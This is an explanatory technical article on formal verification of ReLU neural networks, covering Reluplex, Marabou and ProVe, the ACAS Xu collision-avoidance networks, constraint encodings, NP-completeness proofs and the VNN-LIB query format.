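# Formal verification of deep neural networks with Reluplex, Marabou and ProVe

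## What does it mean to verify a neural network?

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove that it satisfies a stated rule on every input in some region, including inputs nobody has tested. If the rule fails somewhere in that region, a good verifier produces an input that violates it. Demand for verification comes largely from safety-critical uses such as aircraft collision avoidance, where a good average score on test data is a weak reason to trust a network.

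In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues at Stanford released a verifier called Reluplex. Their paper, *Reluplex*, reported proofs about networks ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. Its successor, Marabou, began as a complete rewrite and has since changed a good deal, as *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli separately developed a third tool, ProVe, for networks that learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. They presented it in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

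### ReLU networks and policies

A feed-forward network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers. Each hidden layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every result. In the networks that matter here the function is the ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with 0. If $V_{i-1}$ holds the values of one layer, $W_i$ the weights and $B_i$ the constants, the next hidden layer is

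$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i).$$

The output layer usually computes weighted sums with no activation function. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. For any fixed set of active ReLUs, the whole network is a single linear map (plus constants), which is easy to analyse, but different inputs activate different ReLUs.

A toy example helps. Take one input $x$, two hidden nodes that compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and an output that adds them. The result is $|x|$: two linear pieces joined at 0. Katz and colleagues use this network as their running example. (They describe its output as always identical to its input, which is true only when the input is not negative.)

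A policy network serves as an agent's decision rule. Its inputs are the agent's observations, and it usually has one output per available action, which gives that action's score. The agent takes the action with the best score. The best score is the highest in some systems and the lowest in others, so a property of the scores can't be interpreted without knowing which convention the system uses.

### The ACAS Xu networks

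The field's standard test case is a set of 45 small policy networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had computed a score for each piece of advice in every encounter on a fixed grid and stored the scores in a lookup table. Even after heavy thinning, the table held 600 million scores for 120 million grid points and took up more than 2 GB, according to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. This was too much for certified avionics hardware, so they trained a network to imitate the table. A single large network could be stored but was fifty times slower than a lookup, so they replaced it with many small ones.

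Seven quantities describe an encounter. Five of them are the inputs of each network:

- the distance $\rho$ to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- the angle $\theta$ to the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading $\psi$, relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

The remaining two variables, the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, select which network to use. Since $\tau$ takes nine values and the previous advisory takes five, there are 45 networks.

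Each network has five outputs, one per advisory. "Clear of conflict" means that no manoeuvre is necessary; the others are weak left and weak right (turns of 1.5 degrees per second) and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). In the version that Katz and colleagues verified, every network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and the advisory with the lowest score is selected. The full set of 45 networks needs less than 3 MB. Julian and colleagues describe a slightly different set, with 45 nodes per layer instead of 50, in which the advisory with the highest score is selected, so details from the two papers are not interchangeable.

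These networks were prototypes. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues explain in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) that the operational system relies on certified tables, and they compare five of the 45 networks with those tables, point by point. The networks agreed with the tables on 92% to 99% of points where the tables give "clear of conflict", but agreement was poor, at 57% to 70%, where the tables call for a turn and a mistake would matter most.

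Boniol and colleagues also report that several rules from the Reluplex experiments fail on the tables themselves, though this is less serious than it sounds. One such rule requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex proved it only for a network whose previous advisory is "clear of conflict". The table for that previous advisory also satisfies the rule; the violations are in the tables for previous right turns, which the original proof did not cover. Two more of the failing rules concern the size of a score, which Boniol and colleagues' encoding cannot express directly because it keeps only the winning advisory. Still, a proof about one of these networks applies only to that network, not to the table it imitates or to an aircraft.

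### Why testing is not enough

Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million for their networks, but still wrote that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state. It cannot because the input region is continuous and contains infinitely many points, of which tests can check only finitely many.

One might hope that a network which behaves well at a dense set of points also behaves well between them. Nothing about ReLU networks in general supports that. Three ReLUs are enough to build a spike:

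$$\frac{1}{\delta}\Big[\max(0, x-a) - 2\max(0, x-a-\delta) + \max(0, x-a-2\delta)\Big].$$

This function is 0 everywhere except between $a$ and $a + 2\delta$, where it rises to 1 and falls back to 0. However many points a tester picks, such a spike can fit between two of them, so a network can pass every test and still break the rule. Real networks may not contain spikes this extreme, but they have a milder form of the problem, since tiny changes to an input can flip a classifier's answer. Ruling out spikes requires a limit on how steeply the output can change. Test results cannot provide that limit, so it has to come from analyzing the weights, which is already a form of verification.

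### The verification problem

The problem has three ingredients: a network $N$, an input region $X$ and an output condition $Y$. In the formulation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a property is the claim

$$x \in X \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) \in Y.$$

Verifiers such as Reluplex search for a counterexample, an $x$ in $X$ with $N(x)$ outside $Y$. The property holds exactly when no such $x$ exists. The query is whether such an $x$ exists. In the tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, Isac (2026) writes it as $\varphi(x) \wedge \neg\psi(N(x))$, meaning that the input satisfies the input condition $\varphi$ and the output fails the output condition $\psi$.

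One of the ACAS Xu properties shows what this looks like in practice. In words, if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The words are too vague to prove anything about, so Katz and colleagues gave $X$ exact limits:

- $1500 \le \rho \le 1800$ feet
- $-0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06$ radians
- $\psi \ge 3.10$ radians, which is nearly head-on
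- own speed of at least 980 feet per second
- intruder speed of at least 960 feet per second

A violation is a point in this box where the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four scores. The solver therefore searches for five input values within these limits that satisfy four inequalities between the outputs. Reluplex showed that no such point exists for any of the 42 networks to which the rule applied.

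Rules like this one, which compare outputs with each other, are decision properties. Other properties limit a single output. For example, another ACAS Xu rule requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay at or below 1500 when the intruder is far away and slow. Robustness of an image classifier takes the same form, where $X$ is the set of all images within a small distance of a given picture and $Y$ is the condition that the original label still ranks first. A violation is any image in $X$ for which some other label ranks first, so the query contains an "or".

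A query is now usually a pair of files, one with the network and one with the conditions. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the latest version of the standard format for the conditions. Because the network has its own file, a verifier can work on the same file that will run in deployment.

### Verdicts

An input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$ is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A counterexample doesn't always reveal a fault in the network, because the property being verified may itself be wrong. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 networks to the rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. The rule later turned out to be mistaken. The behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory.

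The two verdicts are usually called SAT and UNSAT. SAT, for "satisfiable", means that some input satisfies the query, so a violation exists and the property is false. UNSAT means that no input does, so the property holds. Reluplex and Marabou use this convention, as does the field's annual competition, whose latest edition Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report on in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Corsi and colleagues reverse the terms in the ProVe paper, using SAT when the network respects the property and UNSAT when it violates it. All the sections below use the first convention, even when discussing ProVe.

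A verifier is sound if it never gives a wrong verdict, and complete if it always reaches a verdict when given enough time. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. Liu and colleagues apply soundness only to the verdict that a property holds, and count a false report of a violation as a failure of completeness. The Reluplex algorithm and the core procedure in Marabou are both sound and complete when they use exact real numbers, but the programs that implement them compute with rounded numbers.

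Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves it quickly in every case. Users therefore set a time limit, and a run that reaches the limit ends in a timeout. A timeout leaves the property undecided and is not even weak evidence that it holds. For example, Reluplex timed out while checking that one network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. The input region for that property covered almost the entire range of possible encounters.

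The competition's scoring roughly reflects how researchers rank these outcomes. A tool gets 10 points for a correct verdict, none for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong verdict. When two tools return different verdicts, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample.

### Two families of method

Reluplex and Marabou are among the verifiers that search for a satisfying input. They treat the query as a list of constraints and look for values that meet all of them at once. This is similar to how an SMT solver decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical formulas, which may include linear arithmetic. When they cannot resolve a ReLU constraint directly, they can split the query into one case with the ReLU active and one with it inactive. If every case ends in a contradiction, they return UNSAT.

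ProVe is one of the tools that compute reachable sets. The reachable set is the set of all outputs that inputs from $X$ can produce, and the property holds if that set lies inside $Y$. Computing it exactly is impractical for all but small networks, because the number of pieces that make up the set can grow exponentially with each layer. These tools therefore often compute a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. If the larger set lies inside $Y$, the property holds. Otherwise, the property may be false or the estimate may be too loose.

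The toy network for $|x|$ illustrates both approaches. Let $X$ be the interval from $-1$ to $1$, and let the property be that the output never exceeds 1. A search splits on whether the node $\max(0, x)$ is active. If it is active, $x$ is positive, the other node gives 0, and the output is $x$, which cannot exceed 1. If it is inactive, the output is $-x$, which cannot exceed 1 either. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the verdict is UNSAT.

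Interval arithmetic bounds each hidden node between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2, which is too wide a range to prove or disprove the property. The estimate is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two nodes as independent, although they are never positive together. Splitting $X$ at 0 and repeating the calculation on each half gives an output range of 0 to 1 both times, which proves the property. In this small example, splitting the input region is equivalent to splitting on a ReLU, but the two strategies are very different for a network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs.

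The border between the families is not strict. Wu and colleagues explain that Marabou also computes ranges for the network's nodes, layer by layer, each time its search reaches a new state, and uses them to shorten the search. Surveys also label the families differently. Liu and colleagues file Reluplex and Marabou under "search and optimization", while Corsi and colleagues put Reluplex under "optimization" alone.

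ProVe is a separate program that does not use Reluplex or Marabou. It is written in C++ and CUDA so that a graphics processor can work on many small pieces of the input region at once. ProVe estimates the violation rate, the share of the input region on which the network breaks the rule, whereas a search can stop at the first counterexample.

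## How is a ReLU network turned into a satisfiability problem?

To look for a counterexample, a solver needs the network, the input region and the negated property as one list of constraints. Most of these constraints are linear equations and bounds, which computers handle efficiently. The ReLUs are the exception, and how they are encoded greatly affects the solver's performance.

### Variables and constraints

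The toy network for $|x|$, which adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, is small enough to encode in full. Suppose we want to verify that its output $y$ never lies between 0.5 and 1 when $x$ is between 0 and 1. This property is false, so the solver should find a counterexample.

Katz and colleagues give every ReLU two variables: $b$ for the weighted sum that enters the node and $f$ for the value that leaves it. The query then looks like this:

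$$
\begin{aligned}
&b_1 = x, \qquad b_2 = -x, \qquad y = f_1 + f_2 \\
&0 \le x \le 1, \qquad 0.5 \le y \le 1 \\
&f_1 = \max(0, b_1), \qquad f_2 = \max(0, b_2)
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line contains the network's weights, the middle line contains the input region and the negated property, and the bottom line has one constraint per ReLU.

One solution is $x = 0.5$, with $b_1 = f_1 = 0.5$, $b_2 = -0.5$, $f_2 = 0$ and $y = 0.5$. The value of $x$ is the counterexample, and the other values are what the network computes from it. Without the bottom line, the solver could return values that the network would never compute. For example, $x = b_1 = b_2 = f_2 = 0$ with $f_1 = y = 0.5$ satisfies every equation and bound, but the network outputs 0 when its input is 0.

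Larger networks follow the same pattern. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, a verifier built on Marabou, write a query as

$$A v = 0, \qquad l \le v \le u, \qquad f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(b_j) \text{ for every ReLU } j.$$

Here $v$ lists all the variables, each row of the matrix $A$ holds one linear equation, and $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper bounds. The basic encoding of an ACAS Xu network has 610 variables: five for the inputs, two for each of the 300 ReLUs, and five for the outputs. It also has 305 equations, one for each weighted sum, and 300 ReLU constraints. Without the ReLU constraints, the query would be a linear program, which known algorithms solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size).

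### Ways to write a ReLU

The most direct way to express a ReLU in ordinary logic is as a choice between its two phases:

$$(b \ge 0 \wedge f = b) \;\vee\; (b \le 0 \wedge f = 0).$$

Choosing a phase for every ReLU leaves a linear program. With $n$ ReLUs there are $2^n$ combinations of phases, and a solver may have to try all of them. The toy network has four combinations, two of which are possible only at $x = 0$, since $x$ and $-x$ cannot both be positive or both be negative. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which give $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations.

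Katz and colleagues tested this kind of encoding on four general-purpose SMT solvers, using eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks. Each query tested whether one output could reach a given value, and in every case it could. With a limit of four hours per query, two of the solvers answered none and the other two answered two each. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Katz and colleagues attribute the solvers' poor results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs, and also to their use of exact arithmetic, which Reluplex gave up for speed. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding.

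A mixed-integer encoding replaces the "or" with a variable $\delta$ that can only be 0 or 1. It needs bounds $l \le b \le u$ on the node's input, with $l$ below 0 and $u$ above it. The standard version, which *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) sets out, consists of four inequalities:

$$f \ge 0, \qquad f \ge b, \qquad f \le u\,\delta, \qquad f \le b - l(1-\delta).$$

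If $\delta = 0$, the third inequality forces $f$ to 0, and the second then forces $b$ to be 0 or less, so the ReLU is inactive. If $\delta = 1$, the fourth inequality becomes $f \le b$, which together with $f \ge b$ gives $f = b$, so the ReLU is active. The encoding is therefore exact if the bounds are valid, which *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves formally. If $u$ is too small to be a valid bound, the inequality $f \le u\,\delta$ excludes inputs that the network accepts, and the solver may return UNSAT even though the property is false.

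The benefit of this encoding comes from relaxing it. If $\delta$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program, and the inequalities reduce to

$$f \ge 0, \qquad f \ge b, \qquad f \le \frac{u(b-l)}{u-l}.$$

These three lines form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between $l$ and $u$. For the toy network with $x$ between $-1$ and 1, the triangles give $f_1 \le (x+1)/2$ and $f_2 \le (1-x)/2$, so $y \le 1$. Interval arithmetic could only show that $y \le 2$ on the same region. The relaxation proves the exact bound without case splits because it bounds both nodes in terms of the same $x$.

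Loose bounds remove this advantage. Replacing $-1$ and 1 with $-10$ and 10 leaves the encoding exact, but the relaxation now only proves that $y \le 10$. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) also notes that using a single constant $M = \max(-l, u)$ for both bounds gives a slightly looser encoding than using $l$ and $u$ separately. When Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with the commercial solver Gurobi, they set $M$ to "a very large positive constant". Gurobi solved three of the eight queries in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split cases. A very large $M$ makes such splits more likely, so the comparison probably understates what a mixed-integer solver can do with good bounds.

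Marabou now has an optional mode that computes bounds and then passes the whole query to Gurobi. Wu and colleagues added it because Gurobi and Marabou's own search tend to do well on different queries. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that the leading verifiers no longer rely on compact mixed-integer encodings alone and that bound propagation has become central to the most successful tools.

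For Reluplex, Katz and colleagues added a constraint to the solver's language, $\mathrm{ReLU}(b, f)$, which holds exactly when $f = \max(0, b)$. It encodes a ReLU without an "or" or a binary variable, so the query is a list of constraints that must all hold. The solver doesn't have to choose phases in advance. Reluplex can first look for values that satisfy the linear constraints, then repair the ReLU constraints that those values violate, and split only on the ones that are hard to repair.

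### Marabou's auxiliary variable

When a solver splits on a ReLU, it must enforce one phase in each branch. The inactive phase only requires an upper bound of 0 on $f$. The active phase requires a new equation, $f = b$, and adding it forces the simplex engine to recompute its whole table of equations.

Marabou avoids this by adding a third variable for each ReLU before the search begins:

$$a = f - b, \qquad a \ge 0.$$

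The bound always holds because $\max(0, b)$ is never less than $b$. To make the ReLU active, Marabou lowers the upper bound of $a$ to 0. Then $f = b$, and since $f$ cannot be negative, $b$ cannot be negative either. To make the ReLU inactive, it lowers the upper bound of $f$ to 0. Then $a = -b$, and since $a$ cannot be negative, $b$ cannot be positive.

Each branch therefore changes a single number, which Marabou restores when it undoes the split. Wu and colleagues measured that avoiding new equations cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. It also saved a lot of memory, because Marabou no longer stores a copy of the table at every split.

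Bounds can also determine a ReLU's phase before any split. In the toy query, $x$ lies between 0 and 1, so $b_1 = x$ is never negative and $b_2 = -x$ is never positive. The first ReLU must be active and the second inactive, which reduces the query to a linear program.

### Encoding decision properties

Negating a property that compares scores can introduce another "or". Suppose the lowest score is best, and the property is that "strong right" is always the best advisory in some region. A violation is an input in that region for which at least one of the four other advisories scores lower. One can encode this as a disjunction in a single query or run four separate queries, one for each of the other advisories. With separate queries, the property holds only if all four return UNSAT, and a single SAT result refutes it.

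A rule that an advisory is never the best is easier to encode. As with the head-on rule for "clear of conflict", the four inequalities all go into the same query. Rules of both kinds, and mixtures of them, appear among the ACAS Xu properties that Katz and colleagues checked:

| Rule | An input breaks the rule if | Queries without an "or" |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" is never best | it scores at or below all four others | 1 |
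| No strong turn is ever best | "strong left" or "strong right" scores at or below all the others | 2 |
| "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" is best | one of the other three advisories scores lower than both | 3 |
| "Strong right" is always best | one of the four others scores lower | 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is always best when the intruder is distant and not ahead | one of the four others scores lower | 8 |

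The last rule needs eight queries because its input region has two parts, one for intruders on the left and one for intruders on the right, and each part needs four.

Basic simplex can express "at most" and "at least" but not a strict "less than", although extended versions can. A common solution is to count a tie between two scores as a violation. Isac, for instance, encodes a change of an image's label as some other label scoring at least as high as the original. UNSAT then rules out ties as well, but a SAT verdict may be a tie, and the user has to check whether it matters.

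### Why the problem is NP-complete

None of these encodings makes verification easy in general, because deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. A proof of this must show that the problem is in NP, meaning that every "yes" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly, and that the problem is at least as hard as one already known to be NP-complete.

Katz and colleagues used 3-SAT as the known problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three literals joined by "or". A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. If one can quickly turn any such formula into a verification query with the same answer, a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

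The construction has one network input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable becomes $1 - x$. A clause with literals $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ becomes a small piece of network, called a gadget, that computes

$$1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big).$$

The result is 0 if all three literals are 0, and exactly 1 if one or more are 1, because the ReLU caps the sum. The network adds up the results for all clauses, and the query is whether the total can equal the number of clauses.

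For example, take a formula with two clauses:

$$(X_1 \vee X_2 \vee \neg X_3) \wedge (\neg X_1 \vee X_3 \vee X_4).$$

If $X_1$ and $X_3$ are true and the other two variables are false, both gadgets output 1 and the total is 2, so the query has a solution. If $X_1$ is true but $X_3$ and $X_4$ are false, the literals of the second clause are all 0 and the total is at most 1.

However, network inputs are real numbers, and the construction so far does not restrict them to 0 or 1. Setting every input to $1/2$ makes every literal $1/2$. The literals of each clause then add up to $3/2$, and every gadget outputs 1. The query would therefore have a solution for any formula, even an unsatisfiable one.

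Katz and colleagues saw the difficulty and tried to exclude such inputs with a further gadget. For a very small number $\varepsilon$, it computes

$$\max(0, \varepsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \varepsilon),$$

and the query requires the result to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. They claimed that this happens only when $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the claim is wrong. The gadget outputs 0 for every $x$ in the middle of the range, and 0 is an allowed value. In fact every $x$ from 0 to 1 passes the test, including the troublesome $1/2$.

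Their replacement is the toy network for $|x|$, shifted by one half:

$$\max\!\big(0, \tfrac12 - x\big) + \max\!\big(0, x - \tfrac12\big) - \tfrac12 = \big|x - \tfrac12\big| - \tfrac12.$$

This is 0 only when $x$ is 0 or 1. Requiring it to be 0 for every input completes the proof that verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT. Katz and colleagues repaired this part differently in a 2021 extended version of their paper.

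The argument that the problem belongs to NP also had a gap. Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample as the evidence, since one can check it by running the network. But they did not show that if a counterexample exists, there is one with reasonably few digits, and a number with too many digits takes too long to write down. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange used the phases of the ReLUs as evidence instead. A list of phases takes one bit per ReLU, and checking it means solving one linear program. They also showed that a short counterexample exists whenever any counterexample does, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of limited length.

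The original claim of NP-completeness was therefore correct, although its proof was faulty. The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number is fixed, one can try every combination of phases in polynomial time, however many linear nodes the network has.

### How far the hardness extends

Since the networks in the proof are artificial, one might hope that simpler or more natural networks are easier to verify. Sälzer and Lange closed off several such hopes. The problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, even if the property only sets limits on individual inputs and outputs. For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the network needs just $2n + m$ ReLUs. It computes

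$$\sum_{\text{variables}} \big|x_i - \tfrac12\big| \;-\; \sum_{\text{clauses}} \max\big(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big).$$

If the inputs are between 0 and 1, the first sum reaches $n/2$ only when every input is 0 or 1, and the second sum subtracts 1 for each false clause, so the output can equal $n/2$ only if the formula is satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange also proved hardness for networks whose weights and constants take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

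*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests whether hard queries depend on weights with exact values such as $1/2$, by adding small random noise to every weight and constant. It proves that, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average over the noise for every starting network. The proof uses queries in which the gap between "safe" and "unsafe" grows with the size of the formula, so the noise almost never changes the answer. The theorem is about the worst starting networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

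Having few inputs makes verification only somewhat easier. It reduces the number of linear pieces, so a verifier can check them all, but the time this takes grows as a power of the network's size. The exponent is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers, which is 30 for an ACAS Xu network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if 3-SAT takes exponential time, such enumeration is essentially the best possible method for basic questions, such as whether the output is ever positive.

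Every SAT verdict has short evidence, the counterexample. Deciding whether a property holds is coNP-hard, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that this is so even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Unless NP equals coNP, some true properties therefore have no short proof. Calculating what share of the region violates a property is harder still.

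### ONNX and VNN-LIB

Users rarely write these constraints by hand. Marabou builds the encoding from a network file and a property file. The network file is usually in ONNX, a common format that stores a trained model as a graph of operations with its weights. The property file is in VNN-LIB. Marabou also has a Python interface for adding constraints one at a time, which is useful for networks that don't fit the usual formats. In that case Marabou tries to work out the layers from the constraints.

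A VNN-LIB file describes the violation, so the user has to negate the property before writing it down. In version 2.0, the toy query looks like this after an initial line that gives the version:

```
(declare-network absnet
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 0.5))
(assert (<= Y[0] 1.0))
```

Operators come before their arguments, as in the language SMT solvers use. The number in brackets after `real` is the size of the input or output. The hidden nodes don't appear because the ONNX file already contains them.

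Version 1.0 had only the assertions, and it relied on a naming convention to distinguish inputs from outputs. Roy and colleagues report that because it had no formal grammar, different solvers accepted incompatible variants. A query could refer to only one network with one input and one output (each of which could be a long list of numbers), so it could not express properties that compare two runs of a network, such as the requirement that any two similar inputs produce similar outputs. Users worked around this limit by merging two copies of the network into one ONNX file. The verifier then checked a different file from the one that would be deployed, and it could not reuse bounds from one copy for the other.

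Version 2.0 allows several networks in a query. The user can declare that two of them are the same network, or that they share a structure but have different weights, as happens after retraining. Assertions can also refer to the values of hidden nodes.

The new version also makes the author choose a number type. Deployed networks usually compute with rounded numbers such as `float32`, while many verifiers reason as if the arithmetic were exact. An author who writes `real`, as in the example above, explicitly allows the verifier to assume exact arithmetic and accepts that its verdict may be wrong for the deployed network.

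Roy and colleagues also defined precisely what a query means and used the proof assistant Agda to check that the definitions are consistent. They could not do the same for the networks, because ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. VNN-LIB 2.0 instead lists what any such definition must supply. A working group began to write one for part of ONNX in 2024, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

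## How does Reluplex decide a query?

Reluplex extends simplex, a standard method for finding values that satisfy linear equations and bounds. It adds rules for repairing ReLU constraints and for deciding when to split on one.

### Simplex

Simplex keeps a value for every variable and changes these values until all of them lie within their bounds. The equations hold throughout the search, so only the bounds can be violated.

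To set this up, Katz and colleagues give each equation a variable of its own. In the toy network for $|x|$, the equation $b_1 = x$ becomes $s_1 = b_1 - x$, with 0 as both the lower and the upper bound of $s_1$. The whole network becomes

$$s_1 = b_1 - x, \qquad s_2 = b_2 + x, \qquad s_3 = y - f_1 - f_2.$$

This list of equations is the tableau. The variables on the left are basic and the others are non-basic. Once the non-basic variables have values, the rows determine the basic ones. Every variable starts at 0, which satisfies all three rows but may violate some bounds.

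Simplex has two ways to change this state:

- An update changes the value of one non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. If the variable changes by $\delta$ and has coefficient $c$ in some row, the basic variable of that row changes by $c\delta$.
- A pivot swaps a basic variable with a non-basic variable from its row. Simplex solves the row for the non-basic variable and substitutes the result into all the other rows. Swapping $s_3$ with $f_1$, for example, turns the last row into $f_1 = y - f_2 - s_3$. The new tableau has exactly the same solutions as the old one.

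If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, an update can move it back. A basic variable has to become non-basic first, because its row determines its value. Simplex therefore pivots it with a variable that has slack, meaning one that can still move in the needed direction without leaving its own bounds.

Sometimes no variable in the row has slack. Suppose a row is $z = p + q$, both $p$ and $q$ are at their upper bound of 1, and $z$ must be at least 3. Then $z$ can be at most 2, so the constraints have no solution and simplex returns UNSAT. If every variable ends up within its bounds, the current values are a solution. Textbook simplex then has a second phase, which looks for the best solution under some objective, but any solution is enough for Reluplex.

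### Repairs and splits

Reluplex lets a ReLU's two variables temporarily violate $f = \max(0, b)$, just as simplex lets a variable temporarily fall outside its bounds. For example, $b$ might be 0 while $f$ is 0.5. Reluplex can repair such a pair by setting $b$ to the value of $f$ or by setting $f$ to $\max(0, b)$. Either repair is an update, which works only on a non-basic variable, so if the variable is basic, Reluplex pivots it first.

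A repair can push other variables out of bounds. The program that Katz and colleagues wrote always fixes bounds first and returns to the ReLUs only when every variable is within its bounds. It also counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on a ReLU when its count reaches five, a number they chose by experiment. One branch then requires $b \ge 0$ and the other $b \le 0$. The idea is to spend splits on the few ReLUs that resist repair and leave the rest alone. (Marabou still uses simplex but has since replaced this repair procedure.)

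Reluplex returns SAT when all variables are within their bounds and every ReLU pair is consistent. It returns UNSAT when every branch has failed.

### A run that ends in SAT

Katz and colleagues trace the algorithm on the toy network with $x$ between 0 and 1 and $y$ between 0.5 and 1. The table shows the values after each step.

| Step | $x$ | $b_1$ | $f_1$ | $b_2$ | $f_2$ | $y$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
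|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Raise $y$ to its lower bound | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2. Pivot $s_3$ with $f_1$, reset $s_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Repair ReLU 1 by raising $b_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Pivot $s_1$ with $x$, reset $s_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
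| 5. Pivot $s_2$ with $b_2$, reset $s_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the bounds hold after step 2, so plain simplex would stop there. But $f_1$ is 0.5 while $b_1$ is 0, so ReLU 1 is inconsistent. Step 3 repairs it, and steps 4 and 5 pass the change on to the input and the other hidden node. The final values satisfy every constraint and give the counterexample $x = 0.5$. Reluplex found it with three pivots, one repair and no splits.

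The choice of pivot in step 2 affects the rest of the search. Simplex could also have swapped $s_3$ with $f_2$, which would have set $f_2$ to 0.5. ReLU 2 would then hold only if $b_2 = 0.5$, which requires $x = -0.5$, outside the input region. Raising $b_2$ would not help, because the next pivot would return it to 0. The search would recover only by lowering $f_2$ or by splitting.

### A run that ends in UNSAT

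Now let $x$ lie between $-1$ and 1, and ask whether $y$ can be 1.5 or more. It can't, since $|x|$ is never above 1 on this region. The equations and bounds alone do not rule it out, however. They allow, for example,

$$x = b_1 = 1, \quad b_2 = -1, \quad f_1 = 1.5, \quad f_2 = 0, \quad y = 1.5.$$

Here ReLU 1 is inconsistent, because $f_1$ should be 1. Lowering $f_1$ to 1 forces $f_2$ up to 0.5 to keep $y$ at 1.5, and now ReLU 2 is inconsistent, because $b_2$ is still $-1$. Raising $b_2$ to 0.5 moves $x$ and $b_1$ to $-0.5$, which makes ReLU 1 inconsistent again. Repairs could go on forever, but the limit of five stops them, and Reluplex splits, say on ReLU 1.

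The active branch gives $y = x$ and the inactive branch gives $y = -x$. In both branches, $y$ cannot reach 1.5, so the query is UNSAT.

### Deriving bounds

Reluplex can often avoid a split by calculating tighter bounds from the tableau. Take a row $z = \sum_j c_j x_j$, and let $l_j$ and $u_j$ be the bounds of $x_j$. The smallest value that the right-hand side can take is

$$\sum_{c_j > 0} c_j\, l_j + \sum_{c_j < 0} c_j\, u_j,$$

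and if this is larger than the current lower bound of $z$, it replaces it. Swapping $l_j$ and $u_j$ gives the upper bound. The new bounds are valid whatever the current values are, and they can lead to further bounds in other rows.

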